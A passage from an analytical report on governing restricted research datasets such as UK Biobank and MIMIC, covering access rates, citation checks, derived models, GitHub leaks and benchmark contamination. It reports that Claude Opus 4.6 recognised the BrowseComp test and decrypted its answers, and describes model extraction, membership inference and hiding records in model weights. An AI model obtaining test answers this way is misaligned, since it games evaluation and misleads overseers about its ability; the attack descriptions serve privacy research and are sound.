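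By early 2018 Bristol had received 13 requests for its restricted datasets and released seven. Queries about access to sensitive data rose from 19 in 2016 to 34 in 2017. Merrett and colleagues say this work takes far more time than the number of datasets suggests, but they don't give staff hours, so we can't calculate a cost per approval. It also takes time from committee members, who aren't paid for it, and from every applicant's university, which has to find somebody to read and sign a contract.

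Bristol accepts only researchers employed by their institution. That excludes postgraduate students, who seem to have benefited most at Cambridge. Bristol also wants the application to come from whoever will handle the data, so a supervisor could not apply on a student's behalf.

### Asking the author instead

Many researchers avoid this work by keeping the data and promising to share them on request. In *Data Availability Statements of Publications in Journals*, a study of 998 dentistry papers, 40.4% offered the data on "reasonable request". *Data-sharing practices in publications funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research* found that roughly a quarter of 361 papers made similar offers and 6% directed readers to a formal application.

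Such promises often fail. Hamilton, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing*, reviewed 105 studies of sharing in medicine. In 12 of these, researchers had asked authors for data, with success rates from 0% (based on a single request) to 37%. The largest study obtained data from 102 of 1,540 authors, or 7%. Across all 12, 201 of 2,640 requests succeeded, about 8%, but Hamilton and colleagues declined to calculate an average because the studies differed so much. For journals that require authors to share on request, they estimated a success rate of 21% (margin of error 4% to 47%). In the social sciences, success rates have usually been between 20% and 45%, according to *Care to share?*.

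*Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* describes an attempt to get the data from 130 trials. Five of the trials had promised data on request, but none of their teams replied when the researchers followed the stated procedure. Four other teams agreed to share their data but never did. The researchers obtained data from four trials.

Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, emailed 419 authors of medical papers who had offered data on request. Of the 137 who replied, 43 said they were able and willing to share. In their summary, the researchers report that 31% "ultimately provided access", which overstates the result. That percentage counts only those who replied, and the share of all 419 is 10%. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to send data, so the study doesn't show how many of the 43 would have provided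 it.

Repositories seem to grant requests considerably more often than authors contacted by email. Bristol had released data for about half of its requests when Merrett and colleagues wrote, with some still in progress, and IPUMS, the census archive, approved about two-thirds of its applicants. These figures aren't directly comparable with the email studies, because people who fill in a long form usually have a real project, while an author may reasonably ignore an email from a stranger studying data sharing. But a repository also has staff whose job is to answer, and it still exists after the author has retired or lost the files. Applicants who are refused can see the decision, and at Bristol they can appeal.

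Sharing by email can also be less safe, because an author who does reply may attach the file without getting a signature or checking who is asking. Merrett and colleagues worry that too much paperwork could push researchers back to this kind of sharing.

### What users have to cite

Repositories differ in what they ask users to name. The UK Data Service asks users to name the dataset itself, Harvard asks users of its brain scans to name the papers that introduced them, and Cambridge and UK Biobank ask users to name the organisation that collected the data.

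A citation to a paper helps its authors most, because universities and funders count citations when they hire and award grants. It does less for the technicians who maintain the collection afterwards, who may not be among the authors. An acknowledgement of the organisation helps them more if it persuades a funder to keep paying. The Cambridge Centre's director called funding its biggest challenge, and a list of 131 publications is one of the few things the Centre can show a funder. A repository can also compare the listed papers with the purposes users declared.

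Checking whether researchers have met the duty is harder than imposing it. Pankow and colleagues first tried to look up everyone with an agreement and go through their publications, but abandoned this because researchers shared names, changed institutions or had several incomplete profiles. Next they searched academic databases for the names of the datasets. This found little, because authors usually mention a dataset in the methods section or a footnote, and most databases index only titles, abstracts and keywords. Finally, they searched Google Scholar, which covers full texts, for "Cambridge Cybercrime Centre" and common mistakes such as "Cybersecurity Center". They added papers from the Centre's own records and a few known papers that had cited only the article introducing a dataset.

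A DOI in the reference list would have made papers that used the dataset easier to find, since databases index references. Authors who cited only the introductory article credited the people who built the dataset, but a search for the Centre's name couldn't find their papers.

### Citation without use, and use without citation

A citation doesn't prove that anyone used the data. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) examined 1,169 citations of 81 papers that had introduced datasets about software development. Only 440 of the citations (38%) came from work that used the data. For one dataset, the first author was responsible for 67% of the citations that involved use. Pankow and colleagues checked for use by reading the papers, and found that 72 of their 203 did not explicitly use the Centre's data.

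Other authors use data without citing it. Heller, Rickman and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers*, studied five years of papers from a leading conference on medical imaging. More than 20% of those that used public data cited neither the dataset nor the paper describing it. Researchers who have signed a contract to get their data may be more careful, but a missing citation rarely has consequences, and they may have forgotten the terms by the time the paper is ready.

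The Cambridge count is a circular measure of compliance, because a search for the acknowledgement finds only papers that contain it. The Centre's own records add some papers that the search missed, but those records are probably most complete for its own staff and least complete for distant users. The total number of papers that used the data therefore remains unknown. If the list of 131 contains 80% of them, the total is about 164, and if it contains half, the total is 262.

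Heller and colleagues avoided most of this problem by starting with a conference's papers instead of a list of citations. That works when many papers at one conference use the same few datasets. It would be inefficient for Cambridge, whose users publish in criminology, psychology and economics as well as computer science.

The Centre could revive its first idea on a smaller scale by asking 60 randomly chosen licensees for their publications. If 40 of those publications used its data and 30 of the 40 were already on its list, the list would be about 75% complete and the true total would be about 175. The share of the 40 that acknowledged the Centre would give an estimate of compliance with the acknowledgement rule. The estimates of completeness and compliance would both be somewhat too high if people who ignore the rule also ignore the Centre's emails. Asking for an ORCID, a permanent identifier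 for researchers, at registration would make the same check much easier in future.

### Copies that lead to no publication

None of these methods is likely to detect misuse. Someone who uses a tutorial from CrimeBB to steal passwords won't write a paper about it or acknowledge the Centre. The 131 publications show that many licensees did what they had promised, but they provide no evidence about the licensees who published nothing. There are probably many of these, since CrimeBB had 314 requests and 65 publications. Most will have lost interest, failed to load the database or written a thesis that nobody indexed, but the Centre couldn't tell them from a user who passed the files to a friend by looking at its records.

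The survey doesn't fill this gap, because its four sections covered users' backgrounds, their applications, what they did with the data and how valuable they found it, but not breaches of the agreement. Even a direct question would probably have missed a small number of cases. If five of the 452 people invited had misused the data, and had been as likely to respond as anyone else, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them was among the 44 who did. Any who did respond would also have had to admit the misuse to the organisation that could cut off their access. To find copies that users have passed on, a repository has to search the places where those copies might appear.

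## Derived products: labels, search tools, summaries and trained models

Many researchers who apply for a restricted dataset need only part of it. A criminologist may want to know which forum posts are tutorials, and a geneticist may want only the average effect of a variant. If the repository makes or hosts derived products like these labels and averages, fewer people have to keep the raw records. Researchers also avoid repeating each other's work, and new versions of the data stay under the original terms instead of spreading through personal websites. But a derived product can contain more of the original records than its maker realises, especially if it is a table of averages or a trained model.

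### Labels and search at Cambridge

Posts on crime forums are short and full of slang and deliberately obscure wording, so language software trained on ordinary text does badly on them. Pankow and colleagues describe how the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre trained its own classifiers for CrimeBB, its main collection of forum posts. The classifiers label a post as a question, tutorial or comment, for example, and its author as helpful, neutral or aggressive. They also identify whether the author is addressing one user or everyone, and the type of crime discussed, such as malware or identity theft.

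PostCog, the Centre's search site, lets users search posts and thread titles by keyword, filter the results by these labels, read the whole thread around a post and export the results as a spreadsheet. Users can also flag wrong labels, which helps the Centre improve the classifiers. An exported spreadsheet is still restricted data, but a stolen laptop containing one would expose perhaps a thousand posts instead of 129 million.

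Half of the respondents to the Centre's 2025 survey had used PostCog, which was then only two years old. Computer scientists used it slightly more than social scientists, whom the Centre had expected to be its main users, but the survey was too small for that difference to mean much. Some respondents used it for a first look at the data before setting up the full database. Of the four outside students who had started their projects without knowing about PostCog, two later found it by chance and two heard of it from the interviewer. Pankow and colleagues suspect that supervisors who got the data before PostCog existed still tell their students only about the raw files. Emailing every licensee would be an easy way to fix this.

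Labels save work, but their errors spread to every study that uses them. Suppose 5% of posts are tutorials, and a classifier finds 80% of them but also mislabels 5% of the other posts as tutorials. Only 46% of the posts it labels as tutorials would be tutorials. Researchers who have the text can discover such problems. Pankow and colleagues cite a study which found that a widely used toxicity classifier processes only the first 501 characters of a post. Someone with only the toxicity scores would have had little chance of noticing this.

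### Datasets built on MIMIC

PhysioNet hosts datasets that other researchers have built from MIMIC, its collection of hospital records, and users get them under the same agreement as the originals. MIMIC-CXR-JPG, for example, contains 377,110 chest X-rays from MIMIC as JPG images, with labels that software extracted from the radiologists' reports. The conversion shrinks the collection from more than four terabytes to less than 600 gigabytes. Users who need only the labels don't have to download the reports, which are most likely to contain a stray identifying detail. Two teams that use the same labels can also compare their models fairly.

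PhysioNet also offers small demonstration datasets that anyone can download. The one for MIMIC-IV covers 100 patients and leaves out the free-text notes. A student can use it to learn the table layout and test code before applying for the full dataset, the kind of preview some Cambridge users asked for. However, these 100 patients have less protection than the others in MIMIC because people can download their records without promising not to identify them.

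### Results returned to UK Biobank

UK Biobank requires applicants to describe any new variables their research will generate, and requires approved researchers to return their results so that others can use them, according to its oversight committee. If one team measures heart volume in thousands of scans, the next team can start from those measurements.

Returning results is even more useful when the work uses up samples that UK Biobank can't replace, such as blood. EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026) reports that the company IMU Biosciences will profile immune cells in 80,000 of UK Biobank's samples and plans to return the data for approved researchers to use. But each added variable gives an intruder more to match. A detailed immune profile is probably close to unique, so two projects that received it could link their participants even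 if UK Biobank had given each participant a different code in each project.

### Summary tables

Published totals and averages can reveal information about individuals, usually when a number is small. If one table shows 400 patients with a disease and another shows 398 outside a certain village, a reader can work out that two live there. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to merge sparse categories, hide very small numbers and round the rest to a multiple of at least five. They must also calculate totals from the rounded figures, so that nobody can recover the originals by subtraction. Websites that let visitors browse genetic results should have at least 100 participants in each cell.

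These rules don't protect against someone who combines a great many large numbers. Genetic studies often publish allele frequencies, which show how common each genetic variant is among the participants. In 2008 Homer and colleagues, working on forensic DNA, showed that these frequencies can reveal whether a known person took part. They mixed DNA from many people and detected individuals who had contributed less than 0.1% of it.

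Their method needs the target's DNA profile and the variant frequencies in a similar reference population. At each variant, it checks whether the target's DNA is closer to the study's frequency or the reference population's. A single variant provides almost no evidence that the target was in the study. Suppose 30% of gene copies in the population carry a variant and the target has it on both copies. Including her in a study of 1,000 people raises the expected frequency by 0.07 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about one point. But these shifts add up over thousands of variants, and the random errors partly cancel.

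A closely related score shows how quickly this happens. Let y be the target's own frequency at a variant (0, ½ or 1), p the frequency in the population and M the frequency in a study of N people. The score is the sum over all m variants of

(y − p)(M − p).

If the target isn't in the study, the two factors are independent and each term averages zero. If she is, M includes y/N, so each term averages v/N, where v is the variance of y. The standard deviation of each term is about v/√N in both cases. For m independent variants that are about equally common, the total therefore shifts by mv/N, with a standard deviation of v√(m/N). Dividing one by the other gives

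separation = √(m/N) standard deviations.

The table shows how many participants an intruder would detect with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of non-participants, if the reference frequencies are accurate.

| People in the study | 1,000 independent variants | 100,000 independent variants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | Nearly all |
| 1,000 | 26% | Nearly all |
| 10,000 | 9% | 94% |
| 500,000 | 5% | 12% |

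Frequencies for the whole of UK Biobank would therefore reveal little about who took part. Frequencies for 500 participants with one disease would be much more dangerous, because showing that someone is in that group also reveals their diagnosis. A minimum of 100 people per cell doesn't prevent this. The main protection is that the intruder must already have the target's DNA profile. Having one was unusual in 2008, but millions of people have since taken consumer DNA tests. A poorly matched reference population would also lead the intruder to wrongly place more people in the group.

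Within weeks, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed the frequencies from the public part of its genetic database and released them only to approved researchers. In 2018 it made most of them public again after deciding that the benefits outweighed the risk, but it let institutions keep them restricted for sensitive studies, such as those of small, isolated populations.

### What a trained model keeps

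A trained model is also a kind of summary, because training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the training data. Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC, 2024) warns that models fine-tuned on health data may be vulnerable to attacks that identify individuals. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* argues that the risk is of a different kind from that posed by ordinary statistical results, partly because models are so large.

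Some models contain records outright. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so its file has to include those patients. Neural networks have no such list, but an attacker can sometimes get records out of them in one of two ways:

- In an extraction attack, the attacker has the model generate a lot of text or images and picks out those that look like copies. When Carlini and colleagues did this to the language model GPT-2 in 2021, 604 of the 1,800 passages they checked came from its training data.
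- In a membership attack, the attacker already has a record and tests whether the model fits it suspiciously well. As with allele frequencies, this reveals only that the person was in the dataset.

Image generators trained on medical scans can reproduce the scans of real patients. Dar and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, trained generators on several sets of scans and used another program to look for copies. On average, 68.7% of the generated images were copies of real patients' scans, and the models had memorised 37.2% of the training data. Larger training sets and smaller models reduced the copying, while longer training increased it. Many hospitals have only small sets of scans, and these may be the sets they most want to replace with artificial images.

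The results for medical text are more mixed. In 2021 Lehman and colleagues put invented names back into MIMIC's notes, trained versions of the language model BERT on them, and tried to recover which patient had which condition. Simple attacks recovered nothing useful. In the same year Jagannatha and colleagues tried membership attacks on clinical language models and measured leakage of up to 7%, on a scale where zero is no better than guessing. Both teams tested models that are tiny compared with today's. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), from a Yale team, covers larger models, including some fine-tuned on the records of more than 13,000 hospital inpatients. The team found that memorisation was common in every setting they tried, and higher than earlier studies had reported for general text.

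Memorised text does the most harm if an attacker can extract it without already knowing most of it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni et al., 2025) tested a model of coded hospital records by giving it varying amounts of a patient's history. The model revealed more when the attacker already knew more. Few patients are in much danger if an attacker needs a dozen dated laboratory results to learn a thirteenth, but the danger is greater if an age and a rare diagnosis are enough.

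There is less evidence on genetic models. Simple ones, such as scores that add up the effects of many variants, are similar to published summary statistics, so versions of the 2008 attack may work on them. Nemecek and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn DNA sequences the way language models learn text. They planted artificial sequences in the training data to test for memorisation, and found a measurable amount, which varied with the model's design. Planting sequences lets researchers measure memorisation exactly, but artificial sequences may be easier to memorise than real genomes, which are mostly identical from person to person.

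### Rules on releasing models

PhysioNet tells users to treat models trained on MIMIC as sensitive, and to share them through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the data. Its September 2025 notice on language models doesn't mention model weights. Researchers haven't been consistent in how they share these models. Anyone has been able to download ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on about two million MIMIC notes, since 2019, but PhysioNet released the later Clinical-T5 only to approved users. If someone finds an effective way to extract patient information from ClinicalBERT, PhysioNet can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

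NIH is stricter. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models trained on its restricted data, and their weights, as "Data Derivatives". Researchers may train such models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must delete the models when the project closes, unless they renew the project. The notice also lists training among the acts that may disclose data and so break the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with allowing it. The most natural reading is that training is allowed within an approved project.

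Under these rules, a hospital can't adopt a generative model once the project that trained it has ended, and a reader who doubts a published result has to apply for the data and train a new model. NIH has called the ban on sharing a temporary pause, imposed because models may memorise and leak data, and has asked for comments on how to develop and share models responsibly. In December 2025 NIH proposed a single policy for all its restricted data, along with changes to its genomic rules.

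UK Biobank gives researchers much more control. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers own the models they train but must return the weights as a new variable that other approved users can request. They may share a model with outsiders unless it could retrieve participants' records or generate equivalent ones. UK Biobank counts artificial records as equivalent, so researchers cannot share a model that generates realistic participants, even if it has memorised no real person's record. They can probably share a model that predicts heart attacks.

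Researchers decide which side of the line their model falls on, and UK Biobank doesn't specify a test. They usually want to publish the model, so they have a reason to be optimistic, and few medical researchers know how to attack a model. The question is partly theoretical for now. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced that users of UK Biobank's research platform would not be able to download any results when the platform first reopened.

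Some secure platforms don't leave this to the researcher. UK LLC, which combines data from long-running British studies, lets researchers bring models in but allows no model of any type out "under any circumstances". HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, from another British platform, asks researchers to discuss their plans when a project begins. They can then choose a safer kind of model before putting months of work into one that may fail a final check. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) likewise begin with the stage before a project starts.

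### Is UK Biobank right to worry?

In June 2026 UK Biobank's oversight committee wrote that there is a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model to reproduce participants' records from its training data. The committee cited no experiment and applied the claim to AI models generally, which is too broad.

Some trained models are too small to contain the records they were trained on. A simple risk calculator with 200 weights takes up about 800 bytes, so it can't contain the medical histories of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a language model with a billion weights could hold 450 megabytes, or about 900 bytes per participant. That is enough for a fair summary of someone's medical history, although a useful model would use most of its capacity for general patterns.

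The committee's view is reasonable for large generative models. The image experiments show that models can reproduce patients' scans in bulk, and GPT-2 reproduced hundreds of passages from its training text. The evidence is weaker for UK Biobank's tables of measurements. Most participants have one row each, and no experiment described here extracted such rows from a model trained on half a million people. This is a better reason to be cautious than to predict that such a model would reveal participants' data.

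A dishonest researcher could also hide records in a model. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed in 2017 that training code can write data into the least significant bits of a model's weights with almost no loss of accuracy. A model with 100 million weights could carry 200 megabytes if each weight had 16 spare bits. The people who offered UK Biobank data for sale in 2026 had exported participants' records as if they were results. Records hidden in a model would be much harder for a checker to spot.

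A repository could test models trained in good faith by adding fake patient records to the training data and paying someone to try to extract them. The model shouldn't be released if the attack succeeds, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker lacked skill, as in re-identification experiments. These tests also need specialists, whom most repositories don't employ.

### When a derived file stops being the data

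NIH's rule for generative models depends on a model's origin, regardless of what anyone can extract from it. The rule is easy to apply, but it is hard to say where it should stop, because a second model trained on the first one's output also derives from the original data, and so does a journal article. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who combine old clinical recordings with data from commercial headsets to train one general-purpose model. If origin is the test, such a model could fall under every source's agreement, and the strictest would in effect govern the whole model.

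UK Biobank's rule depends on what the model can reveal, which is closer to the harm people worry about. The European Data Protection Board similarly said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data is insignificant. But a model that passes either test can fail it later if someone invents a better attack, and by then thousands of people may have the weights.

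Courts have disagreed over a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 England's High Court held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it didn't store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics. What a data use agreement covers depends on its wording rather than on these rulings, and PhysioNet's ten clauses don't define derived data.

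Derived files in the same format can disclose very different amounts of the original data. A list that labels post 4,812,077 as a tutorial is meaningless to someone who doesn't have the post. A list of patients' codes, birth years and HIV results is also derived, but it still contains the information that matters to the patients.

A better test is whether the file would look about the same if any one person had been left out of the dataset, which is what differential privacy measures. The average blood pressure of 500,000 people passes easily, but an artificial patient with a real patient's rare disease, month of birth and date of operation fails, even if no row in the original file matches it exactly.

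## Copies found in public places

Researchers who publish the code behind a paper sometimes publish participants' records along with it. UK Biobank's data have appeared this way many times on the code-sharing website GitHub. GitHub publishes a copy of each legal notice UK Biobank sends asking it to take files down, so outsiders can count the notices.

### UK Biobank's notices to GitHub

Luc Rocher, the Oxford privacy researcher who criticised UK Biobank's response to the Guardian's test, keeps a running count of the notices UK Biobank files over data on GitHub. Rocher posted the results on the forum Hacker News in April 2026, as Cynddl, in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*. By then UK Biobank had filed 110 notices against 197 code repositories, the folders that hold each project's files and their history, belonging to 170 developers around the world. A quarter of the files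 were genetic, and tables that could contain health records made up another large share.

The total seems to be rising. Rocher and Morley cite the Guardian's mid-March figure of at least 80 notices. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Rocher responded to the June report by saying that the data had leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year". That count may include leaks that never led to a notice, but Rocher gave no breakdown.

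Rocher's count leaves out the leaks that were easiest to fix. When UK Biobank found its first case in 2022, the researcher removed the data immediately, according to Collins (2026) in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*. The campaign group medConfidential (2026) writes in *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* that UK Biobank sends legal notices only after failing to identify or reach the person responsible. The count therefore excludes researchers who delete the files when asked by email. It also excludes anyone who posted the data only on another site, such as Gitee, a Chinese equivalent of GitHub.

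A notice doesn't prove that a file contained participants' data. GitHub checks that the notice is complete, not that the complaint is true. UK Biobank's search software looks for participant codes, among other things. Simulated datasets can contain numbers that look just like these codes, so UK Biobank asks researchers who post artificial data to avoid seven-digit codes. Even a file that contained only real participant codes would reveal little about anyone.

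UK Biobank could settle much of this by publishing its own records. In May 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how many cases had occurred on GitHub in each month since 2022, and how long each had stayed public. Replying for the government, Merron (2026, *UK Biobank*) described the charity as operationally independent and gave no figures. The durations matter as much as the number of cases, because a file left public for a year probably had far more readers than one left public for an hour.

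### How the records get into the code

Most of these leaks probably began with a researcher trying to follow the rules on open science. A typical one might happen as follows:

1. A researcher opens the data in a notebook, a document for writing and running code, and displays the first few rows to check that they have loaded properly.
2. The notebook saves those rows in the same file as the code.
3. A journal accepts the paper and requires the code. UK Biobank's own agreement also requires researchers to hand over their scripts.
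4. The researcher uploads the whole project folder to GitHub, with the notebook and perhaps the data file that the code reads.
5. Somebody notices, and the researcher deletes the file. GitHub still keeps the old version in the project's history, where any visitor can open it.
6. By then, other users may have copied the project to their own accounts, and an archive may have saved it too.

A notebook may expose only a handful of people. The file in which the Guardian found its volunteer held diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants, so someone must have shared a complete table. One reader of Rocher's post suggested that researchers switch from notebooks to ordinary scripts, which don't store results. This would prevent the small leaks but not the largest ones. Another reader, who had worked in the field, wrote that hardly anyone understood how or why to keep data out of a code repository.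 Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but 170 developers made similar mistakes, which suggests a common habit.

UK Biobank's oversight committee classes these leaks as careless or negligent use. It argues that if the data stay on UK Biobank's research platform, researchers will have nothing to upload by accident and the problem "resolves itself". But UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* warns that scripts written for the platform can also expose data in public code. A notebook saves the same rows of data wherever it runs, and researchers were allowed to download their own work from the platform. The platform would prevent these leaks only if somebody checked each notebook before it was downloaded.

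### Why UK Biobank relies on copyright

UK Biobank objects to these files on privacy grounds, but its notices are copyright complaints under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This American law protects websites from liability for what their users post, provided that the websites respond properly when copyright owners complain.

GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* requires the owner to identify the material and sign the complaint under penalty of perjury. If the complaint covers a whole code repository, GitHub disables it. GitHub can't block individual files, so if the complaint covers only some of them, it gives the user about one business day to remove them and disables the whole repository if the user does nothing. GitHub exercises little discretion in this process, so the owner doesn't have to persuade anyone that the leak is harmful.

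The same policy excludes complaints about sensitive data from this process. GitHub has other procedures for them, but these would be awkward for UK Biobank. GitHub removes private information only if it creates a specific security risk, such as identity theft or physical danger. It gives passwords and government identity numbers as examples of such information. The person complaining must provide the line numbers and explain the risk. UK Biobank would have to argue that the records put someone at risk, while telling participants that they contain no personally identifying information. Individuals can ask GitHub to delete their own personal information, but participants would first have to find out which rows were theirs.

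The copyright claim may sometimes be weak. American copyright law protects an original selection or arrangement of facts but not the facts themselves, so it's doubtful that anyone owns the copyright in ten people's blood pressure readings. Rocher suspects that UK Biobank often names particular files in its notices, rather than whole code repositories, to strengthen the claim. A user can dispute a notice, and GitHub then restores the material unless the owner shows within 10–14 days that it has filed a lawsuit. People who have posted medical records by mistake probably seldom want to dispute a notice.

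The main advantage of copyright is that it applies to people who have never signed an agreement. Rocher thinks the recipients of the notices are mostly people whom UK Biobank can't identify and probably never approved. They could be students who got the files from a supervisor, or strangers who copied someone else's project. medConfidential, for example, alleges that lecturers in China have shared the data with undergraduates whose names UK Biobank doesn't know.

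medConfidential concludes that UK Biobank doesn't know who its active researchers are. That goes further than the notices can show. GitHub lets people use invented usernames, so UK Biobank could have a perfect list of approved researchers and still not know which of them owned an account. Some recipients may also be approved researchers who ignored its emails. The notices do show that UK Biobank often couldn't trace a public copy back to a person who would answer for it, which is one of the things registration is supposed to make possible.

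### Copies that outlast a takedown

When GitHub disables a code repository after a complaint, it leaves other users' copies online unless the complaint lists them too, because those users own their copies and may have changed them. If there are more than a hundred copies, GitHub may disable them all once the owner of the material swears that a representative sample contains it. Otherwise the owner has to find and list each copy.

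GitHub has no control over copies on other websites. Rocher knew of about 30 code repositories, roughly 15% of the 197 in the count, that UK Biobank had asked GitHub to remove but that anyone could still find on another website. Rocher added that UK Biobank knew about this website and had got data deleted from it before. Collins says that UK Biobank has had data removed from a code archive that the Guardian mentioned, so such requests can work, but somebody has to keep making them.

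GitHub redacts personal details from the notices it publishes but leaves usernames in the web addresses, so each notice can show where the data used to be. A reader could then look up the same address in an archive. But without the published notices, Rocher couldn't have done a count, and participants would have had to rely on UK Biobank's description of the leaks as "a small proportion of cases".

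### UK Biobank's rules for code

UK Biobank tightened its rules in spring 2026. Training for researchers on code repositories became compulsory on 31 March. By 30 April, they had to search their old projects for participants' data and declare every public code account they held. Since then they have had to run new files through a checking tool before posting them on GitHub. UK Biobank threatens permanent bans for those who don't comply and, if necessary, legal action against their institutions.

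UK Biobank also searches GitHub, Hugging Face and several other sites every day. The first stage scans the full history of every file for patterns such as participant codes, so it also finds data that a researcher has deleted only from the latest version. AI agents then read the project's description, work out what the code does and open the different kinds of file to judge whether they contain real data. People check the results before UK Biobank asks anyone to remove anything.

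If researchers declare their accounts, UK Biobank should be able to email the right person instead of sending a copyright notice. This won't help with people who never registered. Similarly, UK Biobank learns that someone skipped the checking tool only when a scan finds the data. UK Biobank says its scans find new leaks within 24 hours, but others can copy a popular project in that time. The scans look for material connected with UK Biobank, so they may miss a folder that never mentions it.

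The penalties could discourage researchers from reporting their mistakes. UK Biobank suspended a major American university because one of its researchers hadn't taken enough care of the data. That gives colleagues a good reason to check each other's code, but it also gives someone who discovers an old mistake a reason to delete the file quietly and hope that nobody copied it. UK Biobank tells researchers to report accidents immediately and warns that it may stop access for anyone who doesn't. More researchers might report accidents promptly if they were promised leniency for doing so.

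Louise Thomas, a professor who works with medical images, argues in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions that UK Biobank "cannot police the internet". That is a fair defence when a determined thief takes data, but it is less convincing for accidents that UK Biobank had known about since 2022, when it responded by reminding researchers of their legal duties. UK Biobank says the problem grew during 2025 as more journals encouraged researchers to publish code. Compulsory training and a checking tool would have been useful before then.

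### Face datasets after withdrawal

Many datasets made for AI are harder to recall than UK Biobank's, because their makers let anyone download them or gave them to anyone who asked. In 2019 two large image collections disappeared from their official websites after criticism over privacy. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, gathered from the web. DukeMTMC contained video of more than 2,000 people, filmed by eight cameras on Duke University's campus.

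*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited one of these two withdrawn datasets or Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection of photographs. It found that researchers had continued to use both withdrawn datasets. Copies were still available on file-sharing sites, and other teams had published cleaned or relabelled versions that stayed online after the originals were removed. The withdrawals had also not made clear whether people who already had the data should stop using it.

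Research takes months to publish, so some papers that appeared after the withdrawal will have relied on earlier experiments. That delay can't explain later cases such as AdaFace, a face recognition method published in 2022, which Kim, Jain and Liu trained partly on two cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, now asks authors not to use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. Reviewers can enforce this if they recognise the dataset, but a cleaned version often has a new name.

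These cases differ from the UK Biobank leaks because many of the people who kept using the images had not broken any agreement. They had lawful copies, or thought they had, and nobody had told them to delete anything.

### Test questions and chat logs

Makers of AI benchmarks often let anyone read the questions but ask people not to repost them, hoping to keep them out of training data. One example is GPQA, the set of science questions that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base partly recited. Users who download it from Hugging Face must agree not to reveal examples online. The copy on GitHub is in a password-protected file, and the project's page gives the password, so anyone can read the questions but simple automated tools can't collect them.

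ERNIE's developer may have trained it on the official file of questions rather than a reposted copy. Either way, the request did not keep the questions out of the model.

Reposted answers can also reach a model during a test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues studied AI agents that search the web before answering. For about 3% of questions from GPQA and two other benchmarks, the agents found a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face that included the correct answers. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Since this affected only 3% of questions, the agents' overall scores would have changed by less than half a percentage point. That is a small change, but the scores of leading models sometimes differ by no more than that, and the number of copies is likely to grow as a benchmark gets older.

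Encrypting a dataset doesn't always protect it. BrowseComp, a test of web research, encrypts its questions and answers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that on two of the 1,266 questions, its model Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which test it was taking, found the published decryption method and used it to get the answers. In at least one case it used a copy of the test that a third party had posted on Hugging Face.

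There seems to be no comparable count for restricted chat logs such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose licence forbids passing the conversations on. Counting copies by name would miss many, because someone can filter the conversations, translate them or mix them with other data, then upload the result under a new title. Searching the hosting sites for the exact wording of a few hundred distinctive messages would work better, although it would still miss translations. The searcher would also have to establish where each match came from, because some could come from WildChat, whose current open licence allows redistribution.

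### What the searches miss

Rocher's count of 170 developers doesn't give a reliable rate of leaks among UK Biobank users. UK Biobank has had more than 22,000 users, so 170 would be about 0.8% of them, but many of the 170 may never have been approved, and the count leaves out approved researchers who removed their files after an email. The total number of users is also the wrong comparison, because it includes people who have never published any code and so had no chance to leak data in this way.

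A better rate would be the share of public projects using UK Biobank data that contained participants' records. UK Biobank could probably calculate this, because its scanner already searches for such projects. If the scanner had examined 3,000 projects and 197 contained real records, the rate would be about 7%, which would be much more worrying than 0.8%.

A second, independent search could show how many leaks the first one missed. Suppose that UK Biobank's scanner finds n₁ exposed projects, another team using different methods finds n₂, and m projects appear on both lists. The scanner has then found a share m/n₂ of the other team's projects. If it finds the same share of all exposed projects, the total is about

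n₁ × n₂ / m.

If the first list had 200 projects, the second had 60, and 40 were on both, the estimated total would be 300, and UK Biobank would have missed about a third of them. That estimate would probably be too low, because both searches would tend to find the obvious copies and miss the well-hidden ones.

Neither search would reveal much about deliberate misuse, because people who mean to pass on the data have little reason to put them in a public project that mentions UK Biobank. Searches of code-sharing sites therefore mostly find data that people posted carelessly. UK Biobank learned from an anonymous email that its data were for sale in China.

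## The UK Biobank data offered for sale in 2026

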